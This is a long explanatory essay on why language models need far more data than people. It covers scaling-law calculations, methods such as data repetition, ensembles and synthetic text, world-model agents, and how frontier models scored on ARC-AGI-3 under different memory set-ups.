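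The genome might also encode a better rule for adjusting connections. Nobody knows what rule the brain uses, but according to the essay it is probably not much better than the standard method, since biologically plausible alternatives have not matched that method on large models. This is some evidence, but it covers only the rules researchers have thought of so far.

Appealing to evolution in this way partly concedes the point in dispute. It would be unfair to say that people learn from less data if evolution had given them a huge store of facts. But if it gave them good learning rules and drives, people really do learn more efficiently, and evolution is the reason. Byrnes's "simple(ish) core of intelligence" could be an inheritance of the second kind. The essay is right that evolution doesn't explain the gap until someone says what the genome contributes.

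### Whether anything learns in general

Models also have a history of selection. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, argue that developers optimize language models twice. Training adjusts a model's parameters, but researchers also try many designs and keep those that do best on tests. Chemla and Nefdt estimate that laboratories have tested millions of models. A comparison that includes human evolution should also include this search.

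Their argument weakens one conclusion from the experiments on grammar. The neural networks that Yang and colleagues trained had no inborn grammar, but developers have spent years choosing designs that handle language well. Success with such a design doesn't show that an arbitrary learner could do the same. But the design gives a learner much less to start with than the specific grammatical knowledge that Chomsky had in mind, so the experiments are still some evidence that grammar can be learned without that knowledge.

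Chemla and Nefdt also make the more basic point that every learner needs biases. Most people who see the digits 0101010 would guess that the next one is 1. But if all sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, 0 is just as good a guess, and no method will be right more than half the time on average. The "no free lunch" theorems in computer science generalize this result. Averaged over all possible problems, no learner does better than any other, so a learner that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

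People therefore learn only some things efficiently. The game that Dubey and colleagues designed had ladders, keys and monsters because people make games for other people. In another of their games, a princess stood in plain view and the other rewards were invisible. Human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and earned about a quarter as much as a program that moved at random.

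Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful sense. LeCun, one of the four authors, often says the same. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, who is obviously good at chess compared with other people but is easily beaten by cheap software. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they can't see the countless problems they can't learn to solve.

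Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no one has unlimited time or memory, and a real brain can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that nothing can learn every possible problem efficiently, but few people mean that by "general" or care whether a doctor could learn to predict random digits. If general intelligence requires learning everything efficiently, neither people nor models have it, and the objection to calling models generally intelligent becomes trivial. If it means learning roughly what people can learn, as Chollet proposes, the objection remains. Goldfeder and colleagues also partly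 support the objection, because they want to replace AGI with a goal based on how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

Differences in bias could also explain the data gap. People created language, and each generation of children had to be able to learn it. A learner with different biases may need many more examples to learn the same rules. Chemla and Nefdt argue that models' biases differ from ours, because models also learn patterns that no human language could have. A model might therefore be slow to learn English without being slow to learn everything.

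### Learning by acting and with other people

Children also have some control over the data they get. Caroline Rowland and colleagues propose a framework in which this control matters more than the amount of data. *Brains over Bots* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' summary of the framework, says a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Someone who heard words as often as Swedish babies do would hear about 500 billion in that time, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Rowland thinks children do so much better because they explore, combine several senses and learn with other people. They crawl towards a new toy, put it in their mouths or point at it until someone names it.

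An artificial example shows how much choosing one's own data can help. Suppose that a toy boat sinks when it carries more than a certain number of marbles, somewhere between 1 and 1,023. A child who chooses the load can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each trial:

$$\log_2 1{,}024 = 10 \text{ trials}.$$

Someone who only watches boats with random loads has to wait until one carries exactly the limit and another carries one marble more, which takes about 1,500 boats on average. The active learner needs 150 times fewer examples because they can choose each load to test what the earlier ones left uncertain. A language model can't choose its examples during pretraining, and much of what it reads repeats things it can already predict.

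Most of what a child learns is less tidy than this. Rowland's framework summarizes existing research but doesn't measure how much data exploration saves. Sam's model learned nouns without touching anything or asking a question, so exploration isn't necessary for every part of language. Models also act in reinforcement learning, which Patel considers especially wasteful, so acting alone doesn't guarantee fast learning. Exploration saves data only when the learner can tell which action would be informative.

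A patient adult can make up for some of that. When a child points at a zebra and says "horse", a parent can correct the mistake at once. The parent responds to what the child has just got wrong, unlike the fixed progression from easy to hard text that did little for BabyLM entrants.

### What each factor could account for

Earlier learning explains a lot when an adult and an untrained network face the same new task. It can't explain why models need more words than children do, because the count starts at birth for the child and at the beginning of training for the model. Sensory experience is a more plausible explanation for that gap, at least for the meanings of words and everyday facts about objects. It explains less about grammar, which models trained on text alone learn fairly well. Blind people's abilities also limit how much the volume of visual data can explain.

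Choosing informative experiences could reduce the data a learner needs by a factor of a hundred or more in favourable cases, but nobody knows how common such cases are. Biases that suit human language could also reduce it a lot. We can't multiply these reductions together to see whether they explain a hundred-thousand-fold gap, because they overlap. Curiosity, for example, is part of our evolutionary inheritance, works through the senses and produces much of what we later count as earlier learning.

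Together, evolution, the senses and earlier learning make it unreasonable to treat the whole ratio of words models train on to words people encounter as a measure of how badly models learn. They are a much weaker excuse for slow learning after pretraining, because by then a model has priors of its own, including more knowledge of law, programming and medicine than any one person has. If it still needs thousands of examples to learn a skill that an educated adult could pick up from a few, the adult's childhood no longer adequately explains the difference.

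## Whether larger models or better training can close the gap

Part of the gap might exist only because developers have had little reason to close it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that internet text has been so plentiful that it was usually more economical to add new text than to learn more from the old. But web text is now growing by only 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Developers who run short of text could build larger models, which need less data to reach the same loss, or change how they train them.

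### The scaling law

The usual way to estimate what a larger model would save is a scaling law from Google DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the results:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

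$L$ is the average loss per token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. It isn't zero, because nobody can be sure which word comes after "Her favourite colour is". The parameter term, $A/N^\alpha$, is the extra loss from the model's limited size. The data term, $B/D^\beta$, is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text.

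Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed about 240 of the original results from a published chart and found that these constants fit the results badly, because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their own estimates are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. These imply that about 20 training tokens per parameter is optimal, which agrees with the other two methods in the original paper, whereas the original constants imply about 70.

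The exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly the data term shrinks as the amount of text grows. With the corrected value, a developer needs between six and seven times as much text to halve it.

### What unlimited parameters would save

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this law to argue that making models larger can't close the gap. He says even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data a model needs by only a factor of about ten.

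To see where this number comes from, start with a developer who has a fixed budget for computing. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a model with 1% more parameters must train on about 1% less text. The extra parameters reduce the loss in proportion to $\alpha A/N^\alpha$, and the missing text increases it in proportion to $\beta B/D^\beta$. If one of these were larger, the developer could do better by shifting the budget. At the best split they are therefore equal, so the parameter term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term, and the loss above $E$ is

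$$\frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow to fill its place without changing the loss. If $D'$ is the smaller amount of text that the infinite model needs, then

$$\frac{B}{D'^\beta} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^\beta} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

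This gives a saving of about 8.5 with the original exponents and about 7 with the corrected ones, whatever the size of the budget. Patel's "~10" is a fair approximation.

This depends on the best split between model size and training text, though, and many developers deliberately choose a different one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that small models are cheaper to run, so developers train them on far more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. Kim and colleagues mention models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter. Most of the avoidable loss in such a model comes from its size, so adding parameters would save much more data than it would at the best split. The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, and to two illustrative models.

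| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens needed with unlimited parameters | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 190 billion | 7 |
| Small model with 2,000 tokens per parameter | 8 billion | 16 trillion | 91 billion | 175 |
| Frontier model of the size Patel estimates | 5 trillion | 100 trillion | 12 trillion | 8 |

Adding parameters saves the small model so much text only because its developer had used a huge amount of text to make up for a shortage of parameters. The remaining 91 billion tokens are still about 450 times the 200 million words that Patel estimates an adult hears and reads.

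Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The calculation supports him on the effect of size, but it has a weakness as a comparison with people, because the formula estimates how much text one model would need to match another model's loss, not a person's skill. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, even the language models of 2022 predicted the next token better than people do. So after 200 million words, people have learned to reason, plan and hold a job without reaching a frontier model's loss. Nobody has a formula for how much text a model would need to match those abilities.

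### The size of the brain

The same essay suggests that people need little data partly because their brains are so big. If each of the brain's 150 trillion connections counts as a parameter, the brain is thirty times the size of the frontier model in the table. An animal can experience only so much in a lifetime, but it can grow more connections if it can feed them. On this account, evolution therefore produced an enormous network that learns from very little data. AI companies are limited by their computing budgets instead, and training such a large network on so little data would be a very inefficient way to use them.

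The formula gives this explanation only modest support. If it had 150 trillion parameters, the frontier model could reach the same loss on about 20 trillion tokens instead of 100 trillion. That is still 100,000 times an adult's 200 million words. Training the larger model would also take six times as much computation.

However, this calculation applies the formula far outside the data it was fitted to. The brain has over 9,000 times as many connections as the largest model in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit had parameters, and 200 million words is one twenty-fifth of the smallest training set. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the formula worked badly for the five models with the fewest tokens per parameter (under 0.4), and left them out of the main fit. Those five models did much worse than others that used similar amounts of computing. A person has far less text for their size, roughly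 one word for every 750,000 connections, so if the formula is wrong about brain-sized models, it may be too optimistic.

Patel's argument also assumes that the effects of model size and data are additive. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which they interact, and in most comparisons that formula predicts results outside the fitted range more accurately. This casts doubt on the exact saving, but it doesn't mean that enough parameters could replace any amount of text.

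Kim and colleagues offer more direct evidence, because they trained models on only 200 million tokens, the same number as in Patel's estimate for an adult. Their largest model had seven parameters per token, 140 times the ratio implied by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. With suitable training, larger models kept improving, but with diminishing returns. The largest did as well as standard training would with 2.09 times the data, and extrapolating to infinitely many parameters raised that figure only to 2.29. The brain's ratio of parameters to tokens is still about 100,000 times higher than that of any model they trained, so the extrapolation could be wrong at that scale, but nothing in their results suggests that it is.

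Byrnes concedes that the story that the brain is an enormous language model "hangs together", but he doesn't believe it. He says the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer, and that brains keep learning throughout life. If he is right, counting connections as parameters is misleading.

Size is a better explanation for the data inefficiency of self-driving cars. The computer in a recent Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many connections. Like the small model in the table, the car's network may need extra data to compensate for its small size. The essay gives a 60% chance that a far larger network, trained with existing methods on about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. Nobody has tested this, and Byrnes rejects the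 idea that the car's small computer is the obstacle.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more from a limited amount of text is to train on it repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that repeating the text for up to about four passes helped almost as much as adding the same amount of new text, but the benefit fell quickly after that.

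They modelled the decline by calculating how much new text the repetition is worth. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains, their formula has a ceiling. For $U$ unique tokens and $P$ passes, the equivalent amount of new text is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U + U R\left(1 - e^{-(P-1)/R}\right),$$

where $R$ measures how slowly repetition loses its value. If $R$ were 15, for example, four passes would be worth 3.7 times the original text, but a million passes would be worth only 16 times.

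Kim and colleagues found that, with ordinary settings, the loss on new text went up after enough passes over the training text. The models were overfitting, which means they learned accidental details of their training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. Larger models had the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues reduced overfitting with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. A parameter then stays large only if training on the text keeps pushing it away from zero. Their largest models did best with weight decay about 30 times the usual strength. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, report that strong weight decay cuts the penalty for repetition by about 70%,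 but also find a point beyond which further passes over the same text do harm.

Kim and colleagues then trained an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. The models learned from the same text, but each had a different random start and reading order. Averaging helps because each model picks up slightly different patterns and makes slightly different mistakes. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as standard training with 3.75 times the data. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, the researchers estimated that the method could match standard training with at most 5.17 times the data, which would make 200 million tokens as useful as about a billion.

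Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a developer can train one small model on text the ensemble generates. In one case, a model one-eighth the size of the ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

The approach also worked for further training of a pretrained model. Kim and colleagues trained eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and their combined score on three mathematics tests was 40.6%. The same model scored 39.2% after training on all 73 billion tokens with a published method. The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, but some of it came from better training settings rather than from ensembles or repetition. Adjusting the parameters after smaller batches of text was enough to raise the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the comparison model was trained without that change.

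### Making new training text

Developers can also use computing power to create more training data. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) notes that ordinary pretraining teaches a model how words within a document are related, but not how documents are related to each other. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a research paper and the code that implements it, which express the same ideas in different forms.

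The method first searches the training collection for pairs of similar documents. It then trains a model to write one document of a pair from the other. Finally, it runs this model over the whole collection and adds the resulting documents to the training text. To do this well, the model has to identify a document's subject and write something different about it, not just paraphrase the document.

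The method beat repeating the original text in tests on models with 3 billion parameters or more and up to a trillion training tokens. It improved question answering by up to about 60% of what another model gained from 20 times as much unique text. Each additional token helps less than the one before, so getting 60% of that gain would take less than 60% of the extra text. The method is one of the few data-saving methods tested at close to a modern scale.

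A stranger proposal is to train a model on patterns that aren't language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used grids of 144 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a rule determines each cell's next state from the cells around it. Each training sequence has a new random rule, so a model can predict the next grid only by inferring the rule from the earlier ones. Lee and colleagues hoped that practice at finding hidden rules would later help with language.

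They trained models on 164 million tokens of these grids before training them on ordinary text. The models reached a given loss up to 1.6 times faster, even counting the tokens for the grids, and their final perplexity (another way of expressing loss, where lower is better) was up to 6% lower. The grids were also better preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

The result has not held up well. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a 5.4% improvement under the original conditions. They then changed the random starting values of some parameters. This change helped the models without grid training more, and the difference disappeared. With the same computing budget, repeated passes over 100 million tokens of real text beat every artificial alternative. Models also gradually forgot what they had learned from the grids once they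 began training on language.

Stern and colleagues did find a benefit when they added the grids to the full language budget. The benefit appeared with 50 million and 100 million tokens of text, roughly what a child receives, but disappeared by a billion. So the grids may give a model something like a useful prior, which it could also get from a moderate amount of ordinary text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* used the original result as an example of a method that saves both data and computing power, and that example now looks weak.

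### A contest with 100 million tokens

In February 2026, the research company Q Labs started *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a public contest to train the best language model on a fixed amount of data. Every contestant gets the same 100 million tokens of web text, about as much language as a child encounters by age 13, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Some tracks limit training time, but one allows almost unlimited computing.

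The starting model had a loss of 3.402 after 47 minutes on eight processors. By late April, the record was 3.195 on the one-hour track, using the same hardware, and 3.001 on the open track. The progress on the one-hour track shows that good ideas can save data without much extra computing. The one-hour record is also better than the 3.264 reached by the first ensemble on the open track, which took nearly seven hours.

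Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Q Labs, went further in *q0*. They build an ensemble from one model by repeatedly disturbing it, letting it settle again and saving a copy, rather than training every member from scratch. Each new copy also learns from the previous one's predictions, and the method gives more weight to copies that improve the group's predictions on text kept aside for choosing the weights. After 960 passes, the group's loss was 2.987. The team estimates that an ordinary model would need about 12.9 times as much text to match that loss, and 16 times as much to match the group's average score on three sets of simple questions about science and everyday objects.

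Some investors expect large improvements in data efficiency. According to Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026), the startup Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation to build models that learn without massive datasets. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the company may abandon the standard method of adjusting parameters. Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, is raising money for a similar purpose. However, neither company's funding is evidence that it knows how to make these improvements.

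### Practising inside a learned simulation

Repetition and ensembles help a model learn from text. A system that learns by acting can also reduce the amount of experience it needs by learning to predict the effects of its actions and then practising in its own simulation. A chess player does something similar when thinking through a line of play without moving the pieces.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes two recent programs of this kind. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns to play the building game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of other players' videos and a record of their keyboard and mouse actions. It first learns to predict how the picture changes after each action. It then practises in these predicted games, adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward, without playing the real game. It was the first program to learn to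 obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of steps, purely from recordings. It did substantially better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

Dreamer 4 could also learn most of what actions do when only 100 of its 2,500 hours of video included a record of the keyboard and mouse. It used the rest of the video to learn how the world usually changes, just as a child can learn a lot about cups before picking one up. But 2,500 hours is more than 300 eight-hour days of play.

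EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns by playing and also uses its simulation to choose moves. Before it acts, it samples some actions, predicts where each would lead and examines the promising ones more closely. It also revisits old games with its improved model to learn more from them. Researchers tested it on a set of Atari games with a limit of 100,000 actions per game, about two hours of play. On a scale where the human score is 1, its median score was 1.29 and its average 2.43. By this measure, it learns most of these games at least as efficiently as people do.

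The average is much higher than the median because the program does extremely well at some games. It still struggles badly at others, especially those that require a lot of exploration before any reward, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. People can guess what a key is for, as the players in Dubey and colleagues' study did, but a program may play for two hours without finding out. Improving how the program learns from experience doesn't help much until it has had the relevant experience.

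Byrnes questions whether replacing real practice with imagined practice should count as learning from less data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program, played 40 million games against itself. If only 100 of these were needed to learn the rules and the rest could have taken place "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million important. People who are replaying a memory aren't attending to anything new, so they can't add millions of imagined games without missing other experience. He makes the same objection to repeated passes over text.

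Whether he is right depends on why we want to know. The objection doesn't matter to a company that has plenty of computing power but little data, because it lacks real experience. But it is a good objection if we want to compare how people and machines learn. Chollet's measure partly supports it, because it counts a repeated lesson again if the learner hadn't absorbed it. By this measure, a model that goes through the same text 960 times has had more experience than the size of the text suggests.

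Language models do not yet practise in a general simulation of this kind. When they learn skills through reinforcement learning, they mostly make real attempts, because running code is cheaper and more accurate than imagining the result. A learned simulation would be more useful for negotiating a contract or managing a project, where real attempts are slow and expensive. But it would have to predict how people and organizations respond, and no one has built a world model good enough to do that. A commenter on the essay adds that people plan in large steps, such as "drive to the airport", while most programs have to imagine one small action after another.

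### What the gains add up to

Multiplying these savings together would be a mistake, because they are relative to different starting points and some overlap. The models in the Q Labs contest, for instance, are already very large for the amount of text they are trained on, so their results include much of the benefit of size.

Even if the two main reductions could be multiplied, the gap would remain large. Unlimited parameters would reduce the data the frontier model needs by a factor of 8, and the methods of Mandal and colleagues would reduce it by a further 13, for a combined factor of about 100. The frontier model has read 500,000 times as much as an adult, so it would still need about 5,000 times as much. The gap is also large when measured from a small dataset. If training on 100 million tokens is now as effective as training on 1.3 billion was, Alibaba still trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion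 tokens, more than 25,000 times as many as 1.3 billion.

Further gains of this kind may not be enough. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that loss fell at almost the same rate with more text, whichever method they used. Their methods made each token more useful by a roughly constant factor, regardless of the amount of text. Closing a gap of several thousandfold would take many more such improvements that work together, or a method that changes the rate. This supports Patel's view that human learning follows a different curve, as long as loss is a reasonable guide to skill.

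Some of the improvements require a lot of computing. The April record on the open track took 68 hours on 32 processors, which Q Labs estimates is about 27,000 times the computing needed for a single quick pass over the text. Mandal and colleagues went from 256 passes to 960 and raised the estimated saving only from 12 to 12.9. Extra processors can't always speed up training, because each step starts from the result of the one before. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that reaching the best possible result can take too many successive steps to be practical.

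*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects this pattern to continue, with most reductions in data requiring more computing. That is one of its reasons for doubting Byrnes's guess that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. The amount of computing that known methods need is fair evidence about how much the next improvement of the same kind will need, but much weaker evidence about the undiscovered method Byrnes has in mind.

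## How models learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples or actions

Repeated passes, ensembles and extra parameters reduce the data a model needs during training. In-context learning happens after training, when the parameters no longer change, so a model that took trillions of tokens to train might still learn a new task from very little data, at least within one session.

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure this kind of learning. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the solver sees a few coloured grids, each paired with an altered copy, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, OpenAI's best model, at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

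ARC Prize doubts that such scores come only from the examples in each puzzle. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) cites a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC puzzles do, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model's training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. Developers can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions, so that the test puzzles are no longer very unfamiliar. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's competition, which scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, relied heavily on generated puzzles.

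### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, partly to make this kind of preparation harder. It consists of 135 small video games. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and either presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. Each game's first level is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize publishes only 25 of the games, and the other 110 are harder and have mostly different mechanics.

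ARC-AGI-3 has none of the recognizable objects that helped the players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment, and no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. The designers were trying to give people and models similar priors, which Chollet's measure requires for a fair comparison.

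The score depends on the number of actions, meaning moves that affect the game. Thinking doesn't count. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of actions the model took, then

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

With a baseline of 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 would get 1%, though in official runs ARC Prize stops the model at five times the baseline, or 50 actions. A model that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, which can make up for a weaker level in the same game. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first, at the human rate, gets one fifteenth of the points, or 6.7%.

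To set the human baseline, ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to play in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once and without practice. At launch, the baseline for each level was the number of actions the second-best player took. ARC Prize later switched to the median because, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, an early choice in at least one level could rule out the shortest route, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. A model now has to match a typical successful player instead of one of the best, though the switch raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time.

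That is still a demanding standard, because the median covers only players who completed the level, and many didn't. When ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two of the people who tried each game finished it. Players finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of twelve finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score on the public games at about 48%.

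### From under 1% to 100%

In March, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize argued at the time that a model's ability to reason is tied to its knowledge. On this view, models can automate work if their training covered the field well and a program can check the answers exactly, whereas people can reason about things they know almost nothing about.

Scores rose quickly after that. The table shows results on 55 of the private games, including the December results that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next, while in the other set-up it can also keep its private reasoning.

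| Month (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Claude Opus 5 made a large advance without any change of set-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model solved five games that no model had solved before, and that ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. But for the models in the last four rows, the set-up changes the score by 16 to 48 points, which is as large as many of the differences between models.

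### Why the set-up matters so much

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had studied the failures of earlier models by comparing their recorded reasoning with a winning strategy for each public game. OpenAI examined Sol's attempts and concluded that the software connecting the model to the game caused much of the trouble.

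Sol reasons privately before each move. The official software discarded this reasoning after every action, so at each turn Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The software also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 pictures. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarize older text when a conversation gets too long. With retained reasoning and summarization both turned on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

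According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes results from both set-ups, labelled "Standard" and "Provider Adapter" on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The standard set-up gives every company's model the same interface and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way.

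The adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, though, because the human testers could remember what they had just been thinking. We wouldn't judge how quickly someone learns a game by erasing their memory after every move and leaving them a notebook. But ARC Prize does tell the model, in the standard prompt in its paper, that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. Someone who knew they were about to lose their memory would try to write excellent notes, and Astra's notes were evidently not good enough to replace what it had lost.

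The adapter's better record of earlier play may matter more than the private reasoning it preserves. With extended reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% in the standard set-up and 96.7% with the adapter. Those runs presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so the better record may explain most of the improvement.

Other software gives models more help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. In July, two Claude models reached 99% on the public games with this method. But anyone can study the public games while designing such software, and the team used a second model to replay games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, while the human testers had only one attempt. Success on the public games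 also may not carry over to others. For example, an earlier system from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one public game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another.

The provider adapter handles memory much as the company's ordinary products do. It contains no advice about the games, so it can't have produced Astra's result by supplying a strategy.

### Fewer actions than people

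ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to remain "a dividing line between humans and AI", because even a model that solved a game would probably have to explore much more than a person. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing. Once a frontier model has figured out how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as people do.

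Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. It also recorded what each control did and wrote out planned sequences of moves. In a separate set-up that allowed it to run code, it wrote small programs for individual games. In a maze with moving patrols, for example, it began with a route-finding program, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. Those runs shouldn't be compared with people's, because people had no such tools, but they show that Astra was building and testing an account of how the game worked rather than searching through possible moves and getting lucky.

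Astra uses fewer actions by doing a lot of computation. Its 99.9% run cost \$18,817 for 55 games, or about \$342 a game, while the human testers received roughly \$13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each game finished. This cost matters to anyone who wants to use the ability, but it doesn't affect the objection about data, since thinking longer about the same observations adds no new experience.

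The ability is also largely confined to the most capable models. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 in October but only 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6% in November. This fits Li and colleagues' results with much smaller models. So a claim about how well language models learn in context can be true of one model and badly wrong about another from the same month.

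ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but not general intelligence. It said at launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have a narrow format, consistent rules, and definite goals, whereas the real world is complex and open-ended. ARC Prize is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

Low scores on ARC Prize's games can show that AGI has not arrived even if high scores don't show that it has. A general intelligence needs to be able to learn simple games, but a system that can learn them may still lack something else that general intelligence requires. This answers a critic who might complain that ARC Prize has changed its standard since it released the human results, when it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." However, ARC Prize has lost its clearest evidence that frontier models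 fail its own definition of AGI.

### Learning from a book

People also learn from explanations, which ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves out. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced a test based on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, then asked them to translate new ones. One person learned from the same materials for comparison. On a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a correct translation, the person scored 51.6 when translating into English and 57.0 into Kalamang. The best models scored 44.7 and 45.8. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro could translate into Kalamang about as well as the person.

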